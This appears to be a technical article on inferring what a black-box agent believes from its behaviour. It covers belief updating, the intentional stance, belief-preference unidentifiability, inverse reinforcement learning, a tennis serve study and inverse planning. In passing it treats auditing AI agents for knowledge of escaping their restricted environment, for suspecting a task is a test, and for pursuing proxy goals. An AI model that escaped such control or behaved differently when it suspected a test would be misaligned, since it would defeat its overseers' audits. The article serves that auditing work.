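# Inferring What a Black-Box Agent Believes from Its Goal-Directed Behaviour

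## What it means to read beliefs from behaviour

Inferring beliefs from behaviour means working out what an agent would have to take as true for its actions to make sense. An agent is any system that chooses actions in pursuit of goals, such as a person, a chess program, a delivery robot or a language model that carries out software tasks. *Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018) traces the problem to the beginnings of game theory and a 1951 method called fictitious play, in which each player predicts an opponent from how often the opponent has made each move so far. Today the problem matters to auditors of AI systems, who often have only black-box access, meaning they can see a system's inputs and outputs but not its weights or internal activations.

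Suppose an office robot's job is to fetch a toolbox. The toolbox is in the storeroom, but the robot drives to the workshop. It may believe the toolbox is there. It may have a different goal, such as reaching the charging point on the workshop wall. Or it may have the right belief and the right goal but have planned badly, for example by ending its route search before it found the way to the storeroom. The trip alone is consistent with all three explanations, but each calls for a different repair. A false belief calls for a better map, a wrong goal for a review of the robot's training, and bad planning for more computing time.

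### The robot as a decision process

The state is the set of facts that matter to the task at a given moment, such as where the robot and the toolbox are. The robot's policy is the rule that determines its next action from what it has observed and any goal it has been given. A world model predicts what follows from each action in each state. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and reward is the same idea applied to one step of a task. Regret measures how far the agent's performance falls short of the best possible on the same task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of regret for goals that an agent either reaches or misses. An agent with failure rate δ succeeds with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would. If the best possible robot would find the toolbox on 80% of trips, a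 robot with δ = 0.1 finds it on at least 72%.

The robot cannot see through walls. The usual mathematical description of an agent in that position is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It starts with a set of states and a set of actions. Transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a) give the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′, and "Markov" means that this chance depends only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. Observation probabilities O(o | s′, a) give the chance that the agent then receives observation o. A reward function scores each step. Since the agent never sees the state itself, it carries a belief b, which assigns a probability to every state, and it updates that belief after each action and observation by Bayes' rule:

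b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum predicts the state of the world after the action. The factor in front weights each prediction by how well it fits what the agent then observed, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose the robot starts with probability 0.7 on the workshop and 0.3 on the storeroom. It passes the open workshop door and its camera reports no toolbox. The camera misses a toolbox 20% of the time, and when there is no toolbox, it correctly reports none 90% of the time. The toolbox does not move, so the prediction step changes nothing. Multiplying each starting probability by the probability of the camera's report gives 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for the workshop and 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the storeroom. After rescaling, the robot's probability for the workshop is 0.14 / 0.41, or about 0.34.

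It may still be sensible for the robot to go to the workshop. Say it has battery for one trip, the toolbox is worth 10 units of utility, the nearby workshop costs 1 unit to reach and the distant storeroom costs 6. The workshop trip is then worth 0.34 × 10 − 1 = 2.4 on average, and the storeroom trip 0.66 × 10 − 6 = 0.6. The robot does best by driving to the room where, by its own reckoning, the toolbox probably isn't. An observer who took the trip as a sign of where the robot thinks the toolbox is would get it backwards, although the robot's goal is the intended one and its planning is faultless. (Some confusions between beliefs and preferences are provably permanent, however much behaviour of the same kind an observer collects.)

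That calculation used two kinds of belief. The 0.34 is a belief about the present state. The transition probabilities and the camera's error rates are beliefs about how the world works. The robot acts on these beliefs, its subjective world model, which may differ from the truth. A robot that wrongly believed its camera was infallible would have lowered its probability for the workshop to zero on the same evidence. The distinction matters in practice because the two kinds of error are corrected differently. One good look inside the workshop corrects a mistake about where the toolbox is, but repeatedly checking where the lift is now may not correct a mistake about what it will do after the robot presses the button.

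If the agent can see the whole state, an observer only has to infer its beliefs about how the world works. Richens and colleagues study this setting and leave open what an agent with a partial view would have to learn. They also warn that "world model" has two meanings. Some researchers who look inside neural networks use it for a representation of the present state alone, such as the positions of the pieces on a game board. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from reward, it means a model that predicts the next state.

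### Beliefs "as if"

The mathematics does not require the robot to contain a record labelled "toolbox location", and neither does the account of belief in the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981). Dennett's account rests on a method of prediction he called the intentional strategy. The predictor treats the object as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act to further those wants in the light of those beliefs. Dennett claims that any system is a believer in the full sense if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour, and that its beliefs are those that appear in the most predictive interpretation of it.

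On this view, something counts as a believer only if attributing beliefs to it helps us predict what it does. Dennett gives the example of a lectern, which one could describe as believing that it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wanting to stay there. This correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but everyone already knew that and chose the beliefs to fit, so the description adds no predictive power. Treating a chess opponent as a rational agent adds a great deal, because a player usually has many legal moves and this picks out the perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

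Under Dennett's rules for attributing beliefs, an auditor assumes by default that a system believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. For example, a robot may wrongly believe that the toolbox is in the workshop because it saw it there on Monday and someone moved it on Tuesday while the robot was charging. Dennett also admits that two rival interpretations may predict a system about equally well. He thinks this hardly ever happens with human beings, because fewer interpretations fit a system with richer links to the world. A thermostat's "belief" that the room is cold has very little content, since the same inner states could control the water level in a tank. Far fewer interpretations fit a device that can also see people shivering and shop around for fuel. Where a given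 AI agent falls on that scale is an empirical question, and a narrow agent in a narrow task may be closer to the thermostat.

Philosophers call such views interpretationism. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) quotes Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman's version, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if, and only if, the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Robert Stalnaker's older definition, set out in *AI Wellbeing* (2025), shows where the trouble with the robot comes from. An agent that believes something is disposed to act in ways that would usually get it what it wants if that belief and its others were true. An agent that desires something is disposed to act in ways that would usually bring it about if its beliefs were true. Each definition depends on the other, so behaviour constrains the combination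 of beliefs and desires more directly than it constrains either one.

The main objection is that successful prediction does not show that a real mental state lies behind the behaviour. *Fictionalism about Personas*, a paper on language models, accepts that everyday psychology predicts these systems well, but explains this success by treating the personas they present as fictional characters that the model generates. Readers can similarly predict what Sherlock Holmes will do from what he believes, even though he does not exist. Eronen (2017), in *Interventionism for the Intentional Stance*, raises a different worry, that Dennett's account seems to leave beliefs no causal part in producing behaviour. On the rival view, a belief must be an internal state that carries information and can itself cause things. Friedman and Duede (2026) describe this view in *Interpretability (Propositional and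 Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* before criticising the methods that rest on it.

The objection also has a technical version. Decision theorists have proved that an agent whose choices obey certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were using some utility function and set of probabilities. Richens and colleagues point out that this may be true even of an agent that acts entirely at random and has learned nothing about its surroundings. As with the lectern, one can reply that an interpretation is worth accepting only if it predicts behaviour that wasn't used to construct it. That doesn't answer the fictionalist, who already accepts the predictions. Goldstein argues, in a comment on the Substack newsletter pauldfr, that other sciences have no stricter standard for what exists. Tectonic plates exist if they are part of the best theory of the geological data, and on his view beliefs exist if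 they are part of the best theory of behaviour. The philosopher David Chalmers is more cautious in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, and attributes "quasi-beliefs" to language models.

An auditor doesn't have to settle what a belief really is. If an agent moves through a company's network as if it knew the administrator's password, the company has a problem whichever theory of mind is right. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) use this weaker notion of belief, defining it as a probability derived from a model that tracks the agent's decisions. They make no claim about the agent's cognitive architecture. The auditor still needs some concept of belief to make a charge of deception. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that whether a system misled someone strategically or by reflex depends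 on what it believed at the time.

The weaker, "as if" notion of belief is useful only insofar as it predicts behaviour in new situations, which is difficult with language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* describes their beliefs as far more dependent on context than those of people or animals. When an experimenter changes the description of a situation, the model may revise its belief or start playing a role, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Friedman and Duede also distinguish believing something from merely accepting it, which means treating it as good enough to act on. Belief should change with the evidence but not with the stakes, while acceptance shifts with the stakes. A single action cannot show which one is present, so an auditor has to vary the evidence and the stakes and observe which of them changes the behaviour.

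### Environment, goal and policy

Richens and colleagues arrange the main methods around three things: the environment (or a model of it), the goal and the policy. Each method uses two of them to infer the third.

| Method | Takes as given | Works out |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Environment model, goal | Policy |
| Inverse reinforcement learning, inverse planning | Policy, environment model | Goal |
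| World-model recovery | Policy, goal | Environment model |

In planning, a robot uses a map to find a route for its errand. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from behaviour: an observer who knows the building sees the robot repeatedly head for the workshop and infers what reward it collects there. Inverse planning infers which goals would lead a planner to the observed actions, and some versions also infer the agent's belief about the present state. In world-model recovery, the auditor knows the goal, having set the errand, and infers how the robot expects the building to behave.

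Each inference from behaviour back to belief depends on what the observer assumes. If the observer is wrong about the agent's goal, they will mistakenly attribute a strange belief to the agent. Bellot and colleagues consider an agent that has come to pursue a proxy for the utility its developers measure. They show that if the observer can assume nothing about how the proxy relates to the measured utility, the data place no limit on what the agent would prefer in a new environment. Assuming a statistical link between the two restores some limits.

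The table has no column for planning ability, which both groups handle by assumption. Richens and colleagues assume an upper limit on the agent's failure rate. Bellot and colleagues start with an agent that always picks the action it believes is best, then relax this to one that reliably rejects an action only if some alternative is better by more than a fixed margin. Under a looser assumption about planning, each action reveals less about what the agent believes.

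What an auditor can infer also depends on whether they only observe the agent or also choose its goals. Bellot and colleagues study an auditor who only observes the agent's decisions, the circumstances and the results. Beliefs are identifiable if such data, under stated assumptions, would single out one answer. Generally the data leave them only partially identifiable, which means narrowed to a range of possibilities. Richens and colleagues let the auditor choose the goals. One of their examples is a maintenance robot that has to either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. If the robot is a competent planner, its choice indicates which option it considers more likely to succeed. An auditor can repeat this with a series of steadily harder alternatives, note where the robot switches, and so bracket a probability that the robot never states. Richens and colleagues prove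 that, with enough such choices, a sufficiently competent agent's policy determines an approximate model of its whole environment.

Inferring beliefs from repeated questions also requires assuming that the agent stays the same between them. Albrecht and Stone note that early methods for modelling other agents assumed fixed behaviour. If an agent learns during the test, its later answers reflect different beliefs from its earlier ones.

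### Two questions for an audit

Auditors mostly want to find out whether an agent knows something dangerous, such as how to escape the restricted environment its developers run it in, and whether it believes something false, such as that the live customer database it is about to delete is a test copy.

Repeated success at a task that requires a piece of knowledge is good evidence that the agent has it, but failure is much weaker evidence that the agent lacks it. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may have learned how its environment works and still perform badly because it plans badly, in which case their procedure can underestimate what it knows. False beliefs are difficult to infer because the methods depend on assumptions about the agent. The main result of Richens and colleagues recovers how the environment really works. To recover the agent's own model, which may be mistaken,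 they have to assume instead that the agent performs well by the standards of that model. Bellot and colleagues mostly assume a grounded agent, one whose beliefs about the effects of its decisions are correct in the environment where it was observed. That assumption is a reasonable starting point for a system trained for a long time in that environment, but it rules out, before the audit begins, any false belief about what the agent's decisions do there.

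## Separating beliefs from preferences

An auditor can offer an agent bets to find out how likely it thinks something is. But the agent's choices depend on what it values as well as what it believes. From those choices, the auditor can infer only the product of probability and utility, and needs a further assumption to separate the two.

### Two agents that accept the same bets

Suppose an AI agent earns points for its work, and an auditor wants to know whether it suspects that the job in front of it is only a test. Call that event E. The auditor offers bets that pay x points if the job is a test and y points if it is real, where either number may be a loss. One agent gives E a probability of 0.5 and values points equally in both cases. Another gives E a probability of 0.8, but values a point earned in a test only a quarter as much as a point earned in real work. To find what a bet is worth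 to each agent, multiply probability by utility in each case and add:

First agent: 0.5 × x + 0.5 × y

Second agent: 0.8 × x/4 + 0.2 × y = 0.2x + 0.2y

The second line is 0.4 times the first for any x and y. A bet that wins 3 points in a test and loses 2 in real work is worth 0.5 to the first agent and 0.2 to the second, so both accept it. They also agree on every other bet and rank any two bets in the same order, so the auditor can't tell them apart by offering more bets.

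Karni, Maccheroni and Marinacci (2022), in *David Schmeidler’s contributions to decision theory*, give the general recipe. Take an agent with probability p(s) for each state s and utility u(x) for each prize x. Choose any positive number c(s) for each state. Then multiply the probabilities by c, rescale them to add up to one, and divide the utilities by c:

p̂(s) = p(s)c(s) / Σ p(s′)c(s′)  and  û(x, s) = u(x) / c(s)

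The c's cancel when we multiply probability by utility, so the new agent chooses exactly as the old one did. In the example, c is 4 for a test and 1 for real work, which turns the probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 into 2 and 0.5. Dividing by their sum gives a test a probability of 2/2.5, or 0.8. Other values of c could give it any probability strictly between zero and one.

### How the classical theorems arrive at one probability

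Decision theorists nevertheless have theorems that derive a unique set of probabilities from an agent's choices. The first sketch of one is in *Truth and Probability*, an essay that the philosopher Frank Ramsey wrote in 1926. Ramsey starts with a proposition that the agent doesn't care about for its own sake, such as that a coin will land heads, and that it is equally happy to bet on or against. The agent must give that proposition a probability of one half, so gambles on it provide a scale for measuring how much the agent values everything else, and that scale can then be used to measure its other beliefs. If the agent is indifferent between something worth 7 for certain and a gamble worth 10 if a proposition is true and 0 if it is false, its degree of belief in the proposition is 0.7. Ramsey required the outcomes of such a gamble to include the truth or falsity of the proposition itself,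 so that the 10 and the 0 already reflect how much the agent cares whether it is true.

Leonard Savage's 1954 theory does not need the special coin. The agent ranks acts, and an act assigns a consequence to every state of the world, as a bet does. Savage proved that if the ranking meets certain conditions, the agent ranks acts by expected utility, with one utility function for consequences and one set of probabilities for states. The best-known condition is the sure-thing principle. If two acts have the same consequence in some of the states, replacing that shared consequence with another must not change which act the agent prefers. Another condition, Savage's fourth postulate, links bets to beliefs. An agent that would rather win a prize if event E happens than if event F happens counts as thinking E more likely, and the postulate requires this preference to stay the same whatever the prize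 is.

How much someone values a prize can depend on the event they are betting on. Karni and colleagues imagine someone who lives where it is usually freezing and prefers a fur coat to a short-sleeved shirt. In a heatwave the preference reverses, so a coat is a poor prize for a bet on a heatwave, however likely the person thinks a heatwave is.

Savage's proof needs infinitely many states. In 1963, Frank Anscombe and Robert Aumann needed only finitely many, because they made the prizes lottery tickets with known odds. *The Anscombe-Aumann Approach*, an online exposition, first allows a ticket's utility to differ from state to state. A further axiom then requires the agent to rank tickets in the same order whichever state occurs. Known odds seem to make it easy to measure the agent's belief in an event E. The auditor offers a choice between a prize if E happens and the same prize with a known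 chance q, and adjusts q until the agent is indifferent.

This method gives the wrong answer for the second agent, which assigns E a probability of 0.8 and values a point at 1/4 if E happens and 1 if it doesn't. A prize of one point if E happens is worth 0.8 × 1/4 = 0.2 to the agent. A ticket with chance q of winning a point, whether or not E happens, is worth 0.8 × q/4 + 0.2 × q = 0.4q. The agent is therefore indifferent when q is 0.5, so the auditor records its probability for E as 0.5 instead of 0.8.

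Yet the second agent breaks none of the axioms. They require the same order of preference in every state, and the agent prefers more points to fewer and ranks tickets in the same order whether it is in a test or doing real work. To get a unique probability, one must also assume that a prize is worth the same amount in every state, and no choice among these bets can show whether it is. Karni and colleagues say that this undermines the foundations of Savage's program of inferring beliefs from choices alone.

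The theorems also assume that the agent has a single set of probabilities. In a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed in 1961, an urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are yellow or green in an unknown mixture. Later experiments confirmed that many people would rather bet on red than on yellow, but would also rather bet on "yellow or green" than on "red or green". The first choice suggests that red is more likely than yellow and the second that it is less likely, so no probabilities fit both. An auditor who sees both choices can at least tell that something is wrong. Mark Machina and David Schmeidler showed in the 1990s that an agent can depart from expected utility in some other ways and still have unique probabilities, but it must treat an event as equally likely regardless of which outcomes depend on it.

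### Aumann's letter and the replies

Aumann (1987), in *Letter from Robert Aumann to Leonard Savage, 8 January 1971*, gave an example that decision theorists still debate. A man loves his wife, and she needs a routine but dangerous operation. He can bet $100 on her survival or on the toss of a coin. He may think her chances are even and still prefer to bet on her survival, because $100 would be worth almost nothing to him if she died. Savage answered that one can imagine consequences apart from the states that normally produce them, even a case in which the wife dies medically but is restored to her husband in good health. This keeps the theory consistent but makes it depend on the husband's attitude to something that can't happen.

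*Do bets reveal beliefs?* (Baccelli, 2015) works through several versions of the story and shows that the problem can sometimes be detected. Suppose the husband thinks the operation has an even chance of failing. If his wife lives, the utility of money to him is simply the amount. If she dies, he becomes cautious, and the utility is the square root of the amount. He can choose between a bet that pays 100 if the operation fails and one that pays 100 if some other event occurs, which has a 10% chance and can only happen if she lives. The first bet is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to him and the second 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he bets on the less likely event. If the prize is 9 instead, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he switches to the first. An observer who varied the prize would detect the problem, because the switch violates Savage's fourth postulate. In another version, the widower would renounce the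 world and count money as a harm. He would then rather bet on something impossible than on his wife's death, which is also easy to detect.

The agent that discounts points earned in tests never reveals the discount in this way, because it shrinks all the payoffs in one state by the same factor. Baccelli also describes a political expert who is sure that a candidate will win, but thinks the result would be so disastrous that no payoff could matter to her afterwards. Anyone who inferred her beliefs from her bets would conclude that she gave the candidate no chance.

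The economist Jacques Drèze answered by dropping the usual assumption that a bettor can't influence the event. Suppose the two agents can choose whether their job is a test or real, with 10 points guaranteed either way. If they care about the difference only because of the points, the first agent has no reason to prefer either. The second counts the 10 points as 2.5 in a test and 10 in real work, so it will give up points to get the real job. By varying the points offered for each job, the auditor can measure how much less the agent values a point earned in a test, and then calculate the probability of 0.8 from the earlier bets. Drèze's own theory uses a preference about timing. An agent with some influence over an event would rather learn the result of a lottery before the event, so that it can act on it. The method doesn't work where the agent has no influence.

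Edi Karni and Schmeidler instead had the agent rank imaginary lotteries over combinations of a prize and a state, with the odds stated. One such lottery gives a 50% chance of "a test, and 10 points" and a 50% chance of "real work, and nothing". Another attaches the 10 points to the real work instead. The first agent is indifferent. The second agent values the lotteries at 1.25 and 5, so it prefers the one that rewards real work. Because the odds are stated, these rankings depend only on the agent's utilities, and its real bets then reveal its probabilities. A consistency condition links the agent's preferences over the imaginary lotteries to its preferences over real bets. A 1983 version, written with Karl Vind, fixed the chances of the states in advance, and Karni and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting probabilities depended on that arbitrary choice. The original version, unpublished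 until 2016, lets those chances vary and gives a unique answer. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler accepted that many probabilities fit and gave an economic reason for selecting one.

Nobody can give an agent a 50% chance that its present job is a test, since the job either is a test or isn't. Baccelli argues that any complete solution needs preferences over such hypothetical options, which choices can't reveal. Economists preferred bets to questions partly because bets show the beliefs on which a person is ready to act, and relying on these preferences gives up that advantage. Researchers can easily ask a language model about hypothetical lotteries, but its answers are still statements about what it would prefer.

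### Rewards in tasks with many steps

Most agents that an auditor cares about make long sequences of decisions. This gives the auditor more data but makes each action harder to interpret, because the agent may have chosen it for its immediate reward or for the situations it leads to later.

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) explains why rewards are hard to recover even when the agent plans perfectly and the observer fully understands the environment. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, never changes what the agent does, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are equivalent to 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. It is also impossible to rule out by experiment that the agent values every state equally, because any behaviour is optimal for such an agent. The remaining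 ambiguity comes from the particular environment. If a robot always drives to the workshop, it may value the workshop, or it may value a charging point that it can only reach through the workshop. If the charging point had a second door, robots with these two goals would behave differently. Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can rearrange the environment at will can remove all the ambiguity that comes from the environment, and that the number of experiments needed grows only logarithmically. When the experimenter has a limited set of environments to choose from, a simple rule that picks the most informative one each time comes close to the best possible.

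Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly which rewards fit. Their agent chooses somewhat at random, taking better actions more often, and a number λ sets how random it is. It also discounts the future, so that a reward one step away counts for γ times its size, where γ is less than one. Let π(a | s) be the probability that it takes action a in state s. Now choose any number v(s) for each state. The reward

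f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

produces exactly the observed behaviour, and v(s) is then how much the agent values being in state s. Suppose γ is 0.9 and we raise v by 5 for the workshop alone. The robot now pays a toll of 4.5 for any move that is certain to take it there, and collects an extra 5 once it is inside. Discounted by one step, the 5 is worth 4.5, so the toll and the refund cancel and nothing about its driving changes. In a building with 10 rooms and 4 actions there are 40 rewards to find. The observed policy supplies 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each room must add up to one, and 10 rewards' worth of freedom remains.

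A second environment can remove this ambiguity. Cao and colleagues prove that if an agent with the same rewards acts in two environments whose transition probabilities or discount rates differ enough, the rewards are identifiable up to a constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition that an observer can compute to check whether the environments differ enough. The rewards are identifiable if and only if the matrix formed by stacking the two environments' transition matrices in a prescribed way has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The paper also proves that no number of environments is enough when the state includes something the agent cannot affect, such as the weather. A robot that gets a bonus on sunny days can do nothing to earn it, so the bonus won't affect its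 actions unless the robot gains control of the weather.

These theorems have a serious limitation for an auditor interested in beliefs, though, because they recover rewards by assuming that the agent already knows the transition probabilities in every environment. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. If the robot doesn't know about the new door, it will keep driving through the workshop, and an observer who assumes it does know will conclude that it likes the workshop.

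In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) count the unknowns when an observer doesn't know the agent's rewards, beliefs about transitions or discount factor. For the building with 10 rooms and 4 actions, their formula gives 431 unknowns, against the same 30 numbers from the policy, so algorithms that estimate rewards and beliefs together need extra assumptions. They also point out that a perfect fit is weak evidence that a reward is correct, because setting each action's reward equal to the logarithm of how often the agent takes it always reproduces the behaviour. That reward may predict the wrong behaviour once the environment changes. Some predictions are the same for every reward that fits, so an auditor can sometimes forecast what an agent will do without identifying its true reward.

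### Does simplicity help?

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, 2018) shows that choosing the simpler of two theories that fit equally well, as scientists usually do, doesn't separate an agent's beliefs from its preferences. The paper splits an agent into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into a policy and includes the agent's beliefs and mistakes. A planner that ignores its reward and always outputs the observed policy fits any reward, so behaviour alone rules out no reward.

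Favouring simple explanations, as measured by the length of the shortest computer program, does little to rule out absurd ones. Any planner and reward that fit the behaviour generate the policy when run together, so a program for the pair is also, give or take a few lines, a program for the policy. A few more lines turn a program for the policy into an absurd explanation, such as a planner that ignores its reward, a perfect planner rewarded only for doing what the policy does, or a planner that perfectly minimises its reward, paired with the negative of the second planner's reward. However complicated the agent is, the lengths of these explanations are within a fixed amount of the shortest possible. The sensible explanation may well be longer, since it also records which of the agent's actions were mistakes, and the policy alone doesn't contain that information.

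Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions beyond the behaviour itself, and note that people constantly make such assumptions about one another. Researchers disagree about how strong the assumptions have to be. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases for Reward Inference* (2019), Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. They had to either know the reward on some tasks already or assume that the agent was close to optimal, and their results were mixed. Knowing the reward on some tasks is a modest requirement for an auditor who sets them. If the agent pursues the goal it was given, the auditor can rule out the absurd explanations, because each of them gets the reward wrong. The auditor still has to separate the agent's beliefs from the rest of its planner.

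### When the reward is known: professional tennis

Knowing the reward isn't enough to determine an agent's beliefs. In the same building, researchers would still have to infer hundreds of transition probabilities from 30 numbers. But Rawat and Rust report that researchers can recover the beliefs if they put reasonable limits on the form those beliefs can take. Their example is a study of tennis that Rust co-wrote.

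Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024), in *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, studied where top professionals aim their serves. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The reward is hard to dispute, with one for winning the service game and zero for losing it. The data came from the Match Charting Project, whose contributors record matches shot by shot. The main analysis covers ten pairings of server and receiver among six former world number ones, with 1,050 to 2,372 serves per pairing, all on hard courts.

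The relevant beliefs are the chance that a serve in each direction lands in and, if it does, the chance of winning the rally. These may vary with the score, with whether it is a first or second serve, and with the directions of the two previous first serves, since repeating a recent motion may be easier. That makes 298 situations and 1,788 probabilities, far too many to estimate separately, so Anderson and colleagues described them all with 32 parameters. They first estimated the parameters using only what happened after each serve, to estimate the true chances. They then estimated them again, also requiring the server's choices to be the best ones given the estimated chances, apart from small random lapses. This second estimate gives the beliefs that would explain the choices.

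The second step works because servers mix their directions. A server who rarely lapses but still serves both left and right in the same situation must think the two directions are about equally good. The estimated beliefs therefore move towards equal chances of winning, even where one direction does better in the data. The same parameters must also fit the outcomes, so the estimates are a compromise between what the server's choices imply and what actually happened.

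The inferred beliefs also depend on how far ahead the server is assumed to plan. Anderson and colleagues modelled servers who think only about the current serve, about the current point, or about the whole game. Nadal won about 79% of his service games against Federer. If he is assumed to plan one point at a time, the beliefs that best explain his serves imply that he wins 81%. If he is assumed to plan the whole game, they imply only 64%, which is oddly pessimistic given his record. Both estimates come from the same serves and differ only in the assumption about planning. On a criterion that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, the point-by-point planner did best for four pairings, the serve-by-serve planner for three, the whole-game planner for one, and a purely statistical description for the other two.

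The researchers conclude that the servers optimise well enough but have mistaken beliefs about their own strengths and their opponents'. The point-by-point planner's serves are close to the best possible given the beliefs attributed to it, but not given the true chances. The researchers calculate that Nadal could raise his rate of winning service games against Djokovic from 71% to about 92% if Djokovic didn't adapt, and they found significant gains for all ten pairings.

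I would treat the size of those gains with caution because the study's own tests give reason to. Anderson and colleagues detected no effect of previous serves on the chances of success for most pairings, yet their case against the servers relies on allowing for one. When they left it out, they could reject equal win rates across serve directions for only two pairings. Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, used nearly half a million serves from over 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates very closely match the theory's prediction that every direction should do equally well. Anderson and colleagues reply that pooling serves from different situations hides the differences. They checked their gains by randomly varying the estimated chances, but they centred the variations on the same estimates that had produced the improved strategies, so the check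 can't reveal an error in those estimates. As they say, the real test would be to have players try the new strategies.

Tennis is still an unusually favourable case because the goal is public and the record of outcomes shows what a well-informed server would believe. An auditor can imitate both conditions by giving an agent a task with fixed payoffs in an environment the auditor understands. This works only if the agent adopts those payoffs, which is far from certain for a language model. The table lists what each assumption in this section would give the auditor and how far the auditor could test it.

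| Assumption | What it identifies | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A prize is worth the same in every state | A unique probability for each event, from bets | In part. Choices that flip with the stakes expose some failures, but a uniform discount in one state leaves no trace in bets |
| The agent can influence the event | How much prizes are worth in each state, and from that the probabilities | Often, if the auditor can offer the influence and confirm that the agent understands it |
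| The agent's hypothetical preferences match its real ones | The same, without any influence over the event | Only where a real choice exists to compare |
| The agent knows how each environment works and plans well | Rewards up to a constant, from two sufficiently different environments | The difference between environments, yes, by computing a rank. The agent's knowledge needs separate evidence |
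| The simplest explanation is the right one | Neither rewards nor beliefs | No. Absurd explanations are about as simple as the simplest one |
| The reward is known, beliefs take a restricted form, and the planning horizon is right | The agent's beliefs about what its actions lead to | In part. The auditor can set the payoffs and compare how well different horizons fit, but can't be sure that the agent adopts the payoffs |

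## Inverse planning: inferring what an agent thinks is the case

In the tennis study, the researchers knew what the server wanted and only had to infer his beliefs. An auditor who doesn't know an agent's goal can use Bayesian inverse planning to infer the goal and beliefs together. The auditor lists combinations of a goal and a belief, works out how a planner with each combination would probably act, and gives more weight to the combinations that make the observed actions likely. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) proposed the method as a model of how people understand one another's actions, an ability psychologists call theory of mind. AI researchers have borrowed the term for programs that answer questions about what someone wants or believes.

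Inverse planning ranks the possible explanations of an action but doesn't remove the ambiguity between beliefs and preferences. The ranking depends partly on how plausible the auditor found each explanation beforehand. *Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2011) gives the example of Harold, who walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds it locked. His walk would look the same under three explanations. He probably wants a book and wrongly believes that the library is open. But he may be almost sure that it is closed and need the book so badly that he tries anyway. Or, if he is carrying a book that is due back tomorrow, he may know that the library is closed and be heading for the returns box.

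### From a left turn to a belief

Suppose an auditor watches a robot reach a junction and turn left. There is a room on each side, and a staff badge may be in either. The robot can't see into the rooms from the junction.

The auditor begins by listing hypotheses, each made up of a goal and an initial belief. In this example there are two, and the robot wants the badge in both. It is 90% sure the badge is on the left in one, and 90% sure the badge is on the right in the other. Each hypothesis needs a prior, which is the probability the auditor gives it before seeing the robot move. Here both priors are 0.5.

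Under each hypothesis, the auditor then applies the update rule from the first section to the robot's belief, using whatever the robot could have seen on its way. This robot has seen nothing relevant, so its belief stays at 90% under either hypothesis. If it had passed a window into the left room, the auditor would have to work out what a robot with each starting belief would have concluded from the view.

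The robot then plans by valuing each action at the utility it can expect if it takes that action and plans sensibly afterwards. Suppose the badge is worth 1 and the robot has time to try only one room. A robot that is 90% sure the badge is in the left-hand room values turning left at 0.9 and turning right at 0.1. These values are reversed for a robot that is 90% sure the badge is in the right-hand room.

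A perfect planner would always take the action with the higher value. Real agents sometimes don't, so the auditor converts the values into probabilities with a formula called a softmax:

P(a | g, b) = exp(β Q(a)) / Σ exp(β Q(a′))

Q(a) is the value of action a to an agent with goal g and belief b, and the sum runs over all available actions. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the agent picks the better action. When β is zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows its choices approach those of a perfect planner. With β at 4, a robot that favours the left room turns left with probability 0.96, and a robot that favours the right room turns left with probability 0.04.

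The auditor then uses Bayes' rule, multiplying each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observed action under that hypothesis and rescaling the results to add up to one. With equal priors, the hypothesis that the robot thinks the badge is on the left gets a probability of about 0.96.

That looks conclusive until the auditor remembers that there is a charger in the left room and that the robot knows it is there. A robot that wants to charge values turning left at 1 and turning right at 0. With three hypotheses and equal priors, the figures change:

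| Hypothesis | Value of left | Value of right | Chance of turning left | Probability with two hypotheses | Probability with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the badge, 90% sure it is left | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.48 |
| Wants the badge, 90% sure it is right | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Wants the charger, known to be left | 1 | 0 | 0.98 | – | 0.50 |

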